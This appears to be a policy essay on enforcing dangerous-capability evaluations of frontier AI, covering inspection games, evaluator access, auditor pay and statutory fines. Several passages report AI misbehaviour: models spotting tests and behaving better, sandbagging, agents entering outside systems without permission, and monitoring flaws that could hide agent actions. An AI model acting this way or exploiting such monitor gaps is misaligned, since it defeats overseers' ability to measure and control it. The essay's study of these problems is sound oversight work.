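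Evaluators are often short of time as well. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR expected more elicitation effort to produce higher scores.

Better access to a model reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. Charnock and colleagues point out that limits on queries can leave evaluators with too few results to be statistically meaningful. Evaluators who can see the probabilities the model assigns to its possible next words get less noisy scores. With more time, they can also repeat a test that gave a surprising result, which helps them avoid reporting a danger that isn't there.

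Some models can detect that they are being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of this in about 13% of automated test scenarios, according to LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»*, a 2025 Greek news report. A model that detects signs of a test tends to follow its rules more strictly, so evaluators may see better behaviour than users will. The 13% isn't a false-negative rate, because a model can detect a test and still show its full capabilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that evaluators could not reliably tell which models were deliberately underperforming. They missed some that were and flagged some that were not.

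### A model of missed dangers

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) was an early attempt to work out how much danger imperfect tests would miss. It ranks dangers on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in its examples. Each test checks for one level of danger, and a model can't pass a test above its true level. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test detects danger.

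*Test sensitivity* is the rate at which tests at a given level detect a model that has reached it. The estimate falls short of a level only if every test between that level and the model's true level misses. If sensitivity is a constant k and the model is d units past a danger threshold, the chance that the evaluators fail to notice is

exp(−k × d).

If sensitivity varies along the scale, the total sensitivity between the threshold and the model's true level replaces k × d. The paper compares two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other, with the threshold at level 5. It assumes models become one unit more dangerous each period.

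| | Sensitive tests (k = 2) | Weak tests (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average underestimate of a very capable model's danger | 0.5 units | 2 units |
| Chance of missing a model one unit past the threshold | 14% | 61% |
| Average delay in noticing that models have passed the threshold | 0.5 periods | 1.5 periods |
| Chance of still not having noticed at level 10 | Almost none | 8% |
| The same chance if sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | 41% |

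The last row is probably the most realistic, because evaluators have had less practice at building tests for the most dangerous abilities. If the threshold lies above the level where tests become sparse, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80% with either set of tests. Testing only the highest levels doesn't solve the problem, because evaluators then lose track of how fast models are approaching the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing resources between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

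Competition is also expected to make evaluations less reliable, because companies racing to release models build fewer of the harder tests. Near a deadline, a developer may dismiss a real warning as a false positive and then spend its remaining effort justifying the dismissal.

These delays can be roughly converted into months. In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the length of some cyber tasks AI could do alone was doubling about every eight months. If each doubling counted as one unit of danger, the sensitive tests would be four months late and the weak ones a year late, and several generations of models can come out in a year.

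The theoretical model can inform estimates of q1 because an inspector may rerun the developer's evaluation. Suppose a developer runs a deliberately feeble test on an AI model one unit past the threshold, and the rerun is the inspector's only evidence. An inspector with the weak tests in the table would find the danger 39% of the time, and one with the sensitive tests 86%. The theoretical model can't inform estimates of q0, because it assumes that tests never produce false positives.

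These sensitivities are invented, and nobody seems to have measured them for a real set of tests since. Measuring them would require knowing what a model can do, which is what the tests are supposed to find out. The best available substitute is to see how results change when evaluators change the conditions or use a different test.

### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. It describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The model had to obtain the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research part of the network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6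 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

A model that succeeded 78% of the time would get 12 out of 12 only about once in twenty tries, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. But repeating a test doesn't correct a mistake in its setup. In this test, a wrongly configured router let the models pretend to be connecting from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking in from outside.

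Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other conditions that made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and one of Windows' main password protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

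Other conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. AISI noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. Both models also solved the test every time, so it doesn't measure how much harder a network they could have handled. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, and it describes the results as the models' minimum capabilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

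The result may therefore be a false positive if the law covers what criminals could do to a well-defended company with the public version of the model. If the law instead covers what the model could do after someone stole it and removed its safeguards, testing with the safeguards off was the right choice, though the router error still matters.

Irregular, a different evaluator, got a less dramatic result with the same model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the Hard challenges in the FrontierCyber test and none of the Elite ones. FrontierCyber requires models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, so both results can be correct.

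For enforcement, the main risk is a higher q0. Suppose a developer honestly reports that its model solved no Elite challenge, and an inspector then watches the same model take over AISI's network in every run. The inspector could easily conclude that the developer had tested too little. A developer that had in fact tested too little could use the differences between the tests as an excuse, which would lower q1. An inspector should therefore repeat the developer's test under the developer's conditions, then change one condition at a time. AISI plans something similar for its next version, which will start some models outside the network and others inside.

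### What an inspector can learn from each kind of access

How much an inspector can learn about the developer's own conduct depends on access.

| Access | What the inspector can learn | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| An interface to the model | What the model can do in the inspector's own tests | Whether and how the developer tested it |
| Documents and written answers | The developer's account of its tests, and any contradictions in it | Runs and drafts that the developer left out |
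| Internal logs | Which tests ran, with which tools and results | Work outside the logs, or in logs nobody searched |
| Staff and systems on site | Why managers made their choices, and where else to look | Anything outside the agreed scope |

Most outside evaluators have worked through an interface. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which differ in how much of the model evaluators can examine and how much they are told about it. They think the lowest level, black-box access with minimal information, might suit a minor update to an existing model. For a large jump in capability, they suggest grey-box access with substantial information, such as the developer's own test results. The highest level, white-box access with comprehensive information, might suit a model that could do far more than its predecessors, or a case where the release decision depends on the evaluation.

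METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. Documents like these should raise q1 by exposing contradictions, and they probably lower q0 too, because a developer that did something unusual can explain it. But a developer that wants to deceive its inspector can choose what to hand over.

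METR used both documents and access to unreleased models in a later pilot. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to those models' raw written reasoning. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. With that statement, readers can tell a minor redaction from one that removes the main evidence.

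Even a developer searching its own logs can miss incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and disclosed three in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search, which relied on an AI agent, had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff noticed the set in August while gathering records for METR.

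The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as serious.

So the first search found three of the four incidents now known. This 75% should not be used as a value for q1, because the incidents were not breaches of a testing rule and the searcher was a company that had full access to its own records and wanted to find them. An inspector facing an uncooperative developer would presumably do worse. More encouragingly, preparing the records for outsiders revealed the missing set.

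Researchers on site have found problems quickly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes the earliest case, from March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that they found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI has since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

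The same two nonprofits also spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. On-site access is less useful when inspectors can't examine the evidence or don't have time to read it.

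All these visits suggest that staff on site would raise q1, but we can't estimate q1 from them because nobody knows how many problems the visitors missed. The visits also dealt mostly with how developers control their own agents, not with whether a developer had carried out a dangerous-capability evaluation properly. There is even less evidence on q0, since no outsider has yet reported how often an assessor criticises a developer that did everything right.

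A regulator could measure how often its inspectors miss breaches by planting known ones in test records, and how often they make false accusations by giving them clean records. Until someone does this, the four levels of assurance described by Brundage and colleagues are a reasonable guide to what an audit can support. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and recommend the second level as the next goal for the leading companies.

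### The terms for outsiders at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators much closer access, on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Six of them have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic will generally try to share design details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval.

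Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR is the only organisation with this access. Anthropic's plan has three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The outsiders whose work is closest to checking a dangerous-capability evaluation therefore have some of the weakest rights, although Anthropic says it will consider extending those rights after the review.

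OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company says it is offering model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and talks with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. Each organisation works on an agreed topic. Apollo, for example, is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developer.

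Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI can't request them just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say that OpenAI declined to confirm it. These terms improve on the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, published only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose the redactions.

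The confirmation rule probably affects both kinds of inspection error. It should lower q0 because it protects developers from accusations based on office gossip. But it also makes employees' tips less useful, and employees are the most likely to know about a deleted result.

Critics think the access is too narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, says none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

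The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is the most important objection for a mandated evaluation. Both companies also chose their own assessors and agreed the terms with them. A developer that was breaking the law would not volunteer the logs that proved it, so inspectors need legal powers like those the EU's AI Office now has.

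### What the budget buys

A testing body needs staff to use its powers. Sexton and the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, both think CAISI, the US testing centre, needs at least $100 million a year, up from $15 million now. An early draft of a bill called the Great American AI Act proposed the same amount. Developers currently submit their models to CAISI voluntarily.

Running the models is a small part of the cost. At the median price of $168 a run, AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would have cost about $2,000. Building the network took five months, with help from a security company and the government's cybersecurity centre. Few people can do that work or spot what is missing from a developer's logs, and those who can are expensive to hire.

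Suppose a full examination of one release costs $10 million, as in the earlier negligence example, and developers release ten frontier models a year. If CAISI did nothing else, $15 million would pay to examine 15% of the releases and $100 million would pay to examine all of them. With inspectors as accurate as those in the running example, examining 15% of releases gives a q1 of 0.075 and a q0 of 0.0075. The smallest fine that deters a violation is then about $1.5 billion, compared with $222 million if the inspectors examine every release.

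More inspections of the same quality raise q1 and q0 by the same proportion, but better access can raise q1 while lowering q0. The smallest fine that deters is the gain from breaking the rule divided by q1 − q0, so both changes reduce it.

Suppose inspectors who can only query the model catch 20% of violators and wrongly sanction 10% of compliant developers. With logs and staff interviews, they catch 80% and wrongly sanction 4%. These rates are invented too, but the direction of the change fits the evidence. For a gain of $100 million, the smallest fine falls from

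$100 million / (0.20 − 0.10) = $1 billion

to

$100 million / (0.80 − 0.04) ≈ $132 million.

Nearly all of this reduction comes from catching more violators. If inspectors still wrongly sanctioned 10% of compliant developers, the fine would be about $143 million. Reducing false accusations matters more to compliant developers than to the size of the fine. Their expected loss to mistaken fines falls from $100 million with interface access to $14 million with better detection alone, and to about $5 million when inspectors also make fewer false accusations. Under the less accurate enforcement, no fine could both deter the developer with a lawful profit of $80 million and keep it in the market. With both improvements, that developer could comply and still make about $75 million.

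## Do inspectors and firms behave as the models assume?

The calculations so far assume that the regulator picks an inspection rate and keeps to it. A real regulator decides every year how much to spend on inspections, and developers know it will be tempted to spend less once they seem to be complying.

In what economists call an *inspection game*, the regulator chooses how often to inspect and the developer chooses whether to break the rule. Each does what is best given what it expects of the other. In the standard version, a larger fine doesn't reduce violations.

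### The inspection game

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer gains $100 million by breaking the rule and pays a $400 million fine if caught. An inspection costs the regulator $5 million and always catches a violator. Catching one is worth $50 million to the regulator, counting everything it cares about, such as preventing harm and justifying its budget.

If the developer always complied, the regulator would stop inspecting to save its $5 million. The developer would then start breaking the rule, the regulator would resume inspecting, and the developer would comply again. The game is stable only when the regulator inspects at random and the developer breaks the rule at random, each at a rate that gives the other no reason to change.

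The developer has nothing to gain by changing when the expected fine equals its gain:

inspection rate × $400 million = $100 million, so the inspection rate is 25%.

The regulator has nothing to gain by changing when the expected benefit of an inspection equals its cost:

violation rate × $50 million = $5 million, so the violation rate is 10%.

In general,

violation rate = inspection cost / benefit from a catch, and

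inspection rate = developer's gain / fine.

The fine appears only in the second formula. If lawmakers double it to $800 million, the regulator halves its inspection rate to 12.5% and the violation rate stays at 10%. Becker recommended replacing inspections with higher fines to save money. In this model, the regulator cuts inspections even if lawmakers raised the fine to improve safety.

The 10% violation rate is better understood as how often a regulator that can't tell good releases from bad ones would find a violation if it inspected, since no executive would decide by lottery whether to skip a test. To lower the rate, lawmakers have to change what the regulator gains or pays. If an inspection cost $2.5 million instead of $5 million, the violation rate would fall to 5%.

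Inspectors' mistakes make the outcome worse. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this game to train language models, in which one model answers questions and another decides whether to audit the answers. It penalizes the auditor for false alarms. Suppose inspectors are only as accurate as those in the running example, and each wrong accusation costs the regulator $100 million in lost cases and credibility. The regulator then has less reason to inspect, so violations have to be more common before inspecting is worthwhile.

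| | Fine of $400 million | Fine of $800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection rate, perfect inspectors | 25% | 12.5% |
| Violation rate, perfect inspectors | 10% | 10% |
| Inspection rate, fallible inspectors | 56% | 28% |
| Violation rate, fallible inspectors | 33% | 33% |

Agarwal and colleagues also note that players who adjust gradually may never settle at these rates. To address this, the researchers change both models' rewards during training, which reduced false answers on programming tests by up to 52%, but a legislature can't revise penalties nearly that often.

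### What a binding promise is worth

These results depend on the regulator being free to change its policy. As *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) points out, a regulator that can commit to a policy in advance can stop all violations by monitoring at a rate slightly above the gain from a violation divided by the penalty. In the example with perfect inspectors, inspecting 26% of releases instead of 25% costs an average of $50,000 more per release and cuts violations from 10% to zero. Larger fines also become useful again, because with a fine of $800 million the regulator could commit to inspecting only 13% of releases.

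A promise to inspect is hard to keep once every developer complies because of it, since every inspection then comes back clean and looks like a waste of money. Legislators could solve this by writing the inspection rate into the law. There are only about ten frontier releases a year, so they could require an inspection of every one, whereas a tax authority could not check all of its millions of returns.

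But the regulator would still choose how thorough to be. A two-day review of documents and a two-month examination of logs could both count as an inspection, and after several years without finding a violation, the regulator would be tempted to choose the document review. Thoroughness is harder to specify in a statute than frequency, so the inspection game probably predicts how thorough inspections will be better than it predicts how often they will happen.

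### Laboratory tests

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested the surprising prediction that fines don't affect violations, using 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. The computer then made half of them potential thieves and half inspectors for 30 rounds. A thief gained 5 points by stealing from another participant, who lost 10. Each potential thief had one inspector, who could pay 5 points to check and earned 10 for catching a theft.

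The punishment for a detected theft was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 points in the other half. The first experiment began with the mild punishment and the second with the harsh one. In theory, thefts should occur 50% (5/10) of the time under either punishment, while inspections should fall from 83% (5/6) under the mild punishment to 20% (5/25) under the harsh one. The observed ranges in the table cover the middle half of the rounds.

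| | Predicted | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts, mild punishment | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Thefts, harsh punishment | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspections, mild punishment | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspections, harsh punishment | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Inspectors inspected less often when punishments were harsher, but the drop was much smaller than the theory predicts, so harsher punishment still reduced theft. Many participants also didn't choose the option with the higher expected score. With the mild punishment and inspections about half the time, many stayed honest even though a theft gained 5 points and had an expected penalty of only about 3. With the harsh punishment, many people stole even though the expected penalty was usually more than 7 points.

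Rauhut and Junker then simulated the game with artificial players. Fully rational players reproduced the theoretical prediction, and those whose decisions were about half random came closest to the human results. They conclude that punishment deters people because people are not fully rational.

Large developers and experienced regulators might behave more like the theory than students in experiments do. A student playing for a few euros may not work out the odds, but a company with $100 million at stake can pay someone to do it. But *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) finds that people learn only slowly in inspection games. At ten releases a year, the whole industry would take three years to go through the 30 rounds that participants played in one session, so a new regulator probably won't cut its inspections precisely enough to cancel out the effect of a larger fine.

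The theory also predicts that paying inspectors more for each catch reduces violations without increasing inspections. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested this with 200 people. Stronger rewards reduced theft but also increased inspections. In both sets of experiments, people responded to their own incentives more than the theory predicts. If this holds outside the laboratory, larger fines and stronger incentives for inspectors would each reduce violations.

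Standard theory predicts that fines deter violations but that bonuses for compliant developers encourage them, because a regulator that has to pay a bonus whenever it finds a compliant developer has less reason to inspect. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, confirm in an experiment that fines deter. In a separate study of employers and workers who play repeatedly, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) find that rewards and sanctions reduce shirking equally well when employers can use them only after an inspection. When employers can use them without inspecting, rewards work better. A regulator shouldn't be free to punish without inspecting, so the finding that rewards and sanctions work equally well is more relevant here.

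### Do firms notice how hard inspectors look?

*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) reports an experiment in which inspectors did the opposite of what the theory predicts. The experiment put 675 people into groups of three. One member could take 1,500 points that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. Another paid to set the probability of detection, from 25% to 85%. Either a group member or the computer chose the fine, from 100 to 1,900 points.

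Larger fines went with more detection when a person had chosen the fine, but the size of the fine made no difference when the computer had drawn it at random. Enforcers may have taken a deliberately heavy fine as a sign that the offence mattered, and so enforced more strictly. That would reassure legislators who worry that a regulator will relax enforcement when fines are large. But the enforcers earned nothing for catching anyone and each group played only once, so this is not a direct test of the inspection game. There is also little evidence on the heaviest fines, because only four groups deliberately chose the maximum.

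The potential offenders knew the fine but not the probability of detection, so Friehe and colleagues paid them for guessing it correctly. About a third thought detection was more likely when fines were larger, a third thought it was less likely, and the rest saw no clear relationship. On average, their guesses hardly changed with the fine. Larger fines still discouraged taking, but only because being caught cost more.

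A regulator that inspects more thoroughly should tell developers, or it will lose some of the deterrent effect. A frontier developer will know from its own experience and its rivals' how often inspectors visit, but it will find it harder to judge how likely they are to spot a doctored report. Publishing the results of trials in which inspectors search records for planted breaches would help, as long as the inspectors do well.

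### How to pay auditors

A regulator could appoint private auditors and pay them for every violation they find. Rauhut's experiment suggests that this would work, but the thieves in it didn't know whether an inspector would check on them. Developers may know how good their auditor is before they decide how carefully to test. An auditor known to be excellent would then deter every violation and earn nothing, because there would be none to find.

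*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) explores this problem with an evolutionary model, in which players try out strategies and copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating the best response. The players are 50 AI companies racing to build new systems and 50 private regulators, which do much the same job as appointed auditors. Unsafe companies move faster but risk a disaster. Careful auditors spend 1 unit more than careless ones and detect 60% of unsafe companies, while careless auditors detect none.

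The government can pay auditors a *bounty* for each unsafe company they catch, or it can pay every auditor a *vigilant incentive* and take the money back from those who missed a violation. The table shows what an auditor earns when the payment is 1.2 and companies behave safely only if their auditor is careful.

| | Careful auditor | Careless auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant incentive | 0.2 | 0 |

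A bigger bounty doesn't help, because the careful auditor still has no one to catch. In the long run, no auditor in the model invests in better methods under bounties, and companies behave as if there were no auditors. Under vigilant incentives, many auditors become careful and companies become safer. Some auditors don't, because once companies routinely behave safely, auditors can relax without losing money. Unsafe behaviour then returns.

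Bova and colleagues warn that bounties would tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent violations, which would raise the false-sanction rate. Under vigilant incentives, an auditor loses money only for missing violations, so it has a reason to report anything doubtful. The regulator would therefore also have to penalise unfounded accusations.

The numbers of companies and auditors in the model don't fit frontier AI, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that large companies may be more forward-looking than a model of imitation assumes. But their argument against bounties doesn't depend on imitation, because they reach the same result with ordinary game theory, in which everyone reasons ahead. The argument also assumes that companies can judge their auditor in advance, which seems likely when the same few organisations audit the same few companies every year.

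The assumption that the government finds out about violations auditors miss is harder to satisfy. Suppose a thorough audit costs $10 million more than a careless one, and a developer will break the rule if its auditor is careless. If the government always finds out, the auditor must stand to lose just over $10 million to have a financial reason to be thorough. If the government discovers only one missed violation in ten, the auditor must stand to lose more than $100 million, which few nonprofit evaluators could repay.

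Planted breaches could help here too. If the regulator secretly added a doctored result to the records in one out of four audits, a careless auditor would regularly miss one, even when every developer complied. Either the developer would have to cooperate, or the regulator would have to use copies of the developer's records.

Paying for results is difficult even when the auditor works for the government. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that delegates monitoring to an agent and sees only how many offenders the agent catches. Four catches among 100 firms could mean the agent checked 10% of them while 40 were breaking the rule, or checked 80% while only 5 were. An agent who gets the same reward in both cases will do less checking. In this model, a larger expected punishment can even reduce deterrence, because it lowers the maximum monitoring the authority can get from the agent.

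The conclusion reverses if the agent cares strongly about stopping crime, because the authority can then only get high levels of monitoring. Some evaluators of frontier models may be like this, since they work for nonprofits set up to reduce AI risk. They might need little financial incentive to look hard, but a regulator would have to watch for excessive suspicion.

### When firms redesign the violation

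A developer punished for one kind of weak test may switch to another. If inspectors fine it for giving the model too few attempts, it could allow more attempts next time but provide worse tools. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models this problem for regulated firms in general. In the model, a sanctioned firm can pay to redesign the harmful practice, and the regulator must then detect the new version before it can sanction the firm again.

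Because sanctions are limited, the model has three possible outcomes. The firm may comply from the start, do harm until the regulator recognises the practice and then stop, or keep redesigning indefinitely. Using AI to improve monitoring can make a firm stop redesigning, but only if the regulator invests more than a threshold amount. Below the threshold, the regulator detects more violations and has more work, but the total harm may not fall.

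An example shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose a developer saves $10 million a month by using a shortcut in its tests. Whenever inspectors recognise the shortcut, the developer pays a $30 million fine and can disguise the shortcut again for $15 million. If inspectors take six months to recognise each new version, each version saves the developer $60 million and costs it $45 million, including the fine. The developer therefore keeps disguising the shortcut, and inspectors bring two cases a year.

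If they speed up to five months, a redesign still makes a $5 million profit. The number of cases rises to 2.4 a year, but the developer keeps using shortcuts. At four months, a redesign loses $5 million, so the developer stops after the first fine. The threshold is four and a half months, and a smaller speedup only creates more cases.

The developer may have AI tools too. If those tools cut the cost of a disguise to $5 million, inspectors have to recognise the disguise within three and a half months. Jin and colleagues likewise find that the regulator's threshold rises when firms use AI to make redesign cheaper.

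Human review is another bottleneck. Jin and colleagues find that if people have to check every alert from an AI monitor, its rate of false alarms matters as much as how many violations it detects. Spending five minutes on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's search flagged would take about 770,000 hours, or roughly 400 years of full-time work for one person. Anthropic had Claude review them, but a regulator might be unwilling to rely on a developer's own model for evidence against that developer.

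This model of one regulator and one firm suits frontier AI better than a population of 50 companies does. The main difference is that a frontier developer changes its tests with every new AI model anyway, so inspectors may face an unfamiliar procedure even when no one is trying to evade them. The threshold is therefore a reason to be cautious about small increases in a testing body's budget, but not to avoid them altogether, because a regulator that can't yet stop redesigns may still deter developers whose redesign costs are high.

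### Weak rules on part of the supply chain

Firms can also respond to a rule by leaving safety work to each other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one company that creates a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe than no standard would.

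Suppose that without a law, the creator contributes 4 units of safety and the specialist adds 2, for a total of 6. A law then requires the specialist's finished product to reach 5. The creator can cut its contribution to 2, knowing that the specialist must add 3, and the product ends up at 5. Without the law, the creator would not have risked this cut, because the specialist might not have made up the difference. Laufer and colleagues find that stronger standards for both companies can improve safety and leave both better off.

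A mandated evaluation applies to the model's developer, so it avoids the worst case in this analysis. The finding is more of a warning to governments that regulate only the uses of AI, or that write a strict rule for developers but enforce it only against their customers. The finding also matters less for dangers that no customer can fix, such as a stolen model that helps criminals make a pathogen.

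### Evidence from water pollution

Environmental regulators have issued fines for decades, and their records show how enforcement works when real money is involved. *Understanding Disparities in Punishment* (Kang and Silveira, 2021) studies how California's water boards dealt with more than 200 sewage plants between 2000 and 2014.

Enforcement became easier partway through this period. In 2005 the state introduced a computer system that let plants report pollution online, and in 2006 it opened an office to help the regional boards with enforcement. Before the changes, 42% of serious or repeated violations led to a fine within four years. Afterwards, about twice that share did. The average fine stayed at about $3,200, but violations fell from 1.39 to 1.10 per plant per quarter.

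This fits the inspection game's prediction that violations fall when enforcement becomes cheaper, although the game doesn't predict that the regulator will also punish more often. Rauhut also found fewer violations and more frequent punishment in the laboratory when inspectors had stronger incentives. A town can't easily close its sewage plant, so the improvement probably came from better behaviour rather than from bad operators leaving, which accounted for much of the improvement in Boomhower's study of Texas oil wells.

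Kang and Silveira mainly asked whether regulators should be free to adjust fines. The boards could consider a plant's ability to pay, its past conduct and the sensitivity of the water, and similar violations often led to different fines. Most of the variation came from differences in plants' compliance costs. If every plant had faced a regulator with the same priorities, the variation in how strictly plants were treated would have fallen by only 11%.

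The paper also uses its statistical model to estimate what would happen if regulators had less discretion. If all plants faced the same schedule of fines, violations would fall by about 6% on average, but total fines would rise, and the plants that posed the greatest threat to water quality would commit more violations. If the fine were a fixed amount per violation, keeping compliance at its current level would require 10% more in total fines.

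But the regulator's priorities could matter a great deal. Kang and Silveira estimate that a regulator that placed a very high value on clean water and saw almost no downside to imposing fines would have halved violations and imposed 77% more in penalties. In the inspection game, this regulator has a larger net gain from each violation it catches.

These estimates come from thousands of violations, which gave the boards many chances to learn what compliance cost each plant. An AI regulator will have a handful of developers and perhaps a few cases a year, so its adjustments will be closer to guesswork. It will also have less reliable reports. In California, plants reported 95% of recorded violations themselves, but most plants were inspected at least once a year and employees could go to prison for falsifying results. A pollutant reading is also easier to check than a claim that evaluators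 tried hard enough. The lesson that applies best to AI is that making fines more certain can reduce violations even if the fines don't increase.

In *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, Shimshack and Ward (2018) ask which firms a regulator should threaten most. They studied 1,001 large industrial plants in 29 American states from 2000 to 2006. In a typical month, about 3% of the plants had a significant pollution violation. Regulators imposed 341 fines, with a median of $5,000, and fined frequent violators about six times as much per violation as other plants.

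Shimshack and Ward find that a given amount of extra enforcement effort prevents ten times as many violations when regulators direct it at infrequent violators rather than frequent ones. Each frequent violator reduces its violations more in response to a tougher threat, but the regulator also has to fine it more often, and each fine takes staff time, court costs and political capital. If one plant breaks the rule in 1 month out of 100 and another in 20 out of 100, the regulator has to carry out the same threat 20 times as often against the second plant.

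The calculation assumes that regulators want as few violations as possible and can easily observe them through honest self-reports. Neither assumption fits frontier AI well. One skipped test on an extremely capable model could matter more than ten late reports, so a regulator may be right to focus on a repeat offender even if that prevents fewer violations overall. With only a few releases a year, it could also take years to identify frequent violators.

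The point about the effort of carrying out threats applies here, probably more strongly. A large developer could contest a fine in court for years, so a regulator with a small legal team can impose only a few. Threatening a developer that nearly always complies takes little effort, since the regulator will seldom have to act on the threat. But if the regulator excuses that developer's first serious violation because of its good record, other developers will have less reason to take the threat seriously.

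## What penalties do current laws and bills set?

The European Union can fine a large AI developer enough to make skipping a mandated evaluation unprofitable, but the American states that regulate frontier AI can't. In the running example, a fine has to be at least $222 million to deter the developer, while California, New York and Illinois can impose at most $1 million for a first violation. Those states also require developers to publish and follow their own safety plans, rather than prescribing an evaluation.

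| Law | Main duty | Who checks | What triggers a fine | Maximum fine | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the model and reduce its systemic risks | The AI Office | Breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, including by refusing information or access | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025 (fines from 2 August 2026) |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise risk assessments at release | No routine inspector; the Attorney General can sue | A missing document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident or a breach of the framework | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
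| New York RAISE Act | As in California | A new state office; the Attorney General can sue | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 1 January 2027 |
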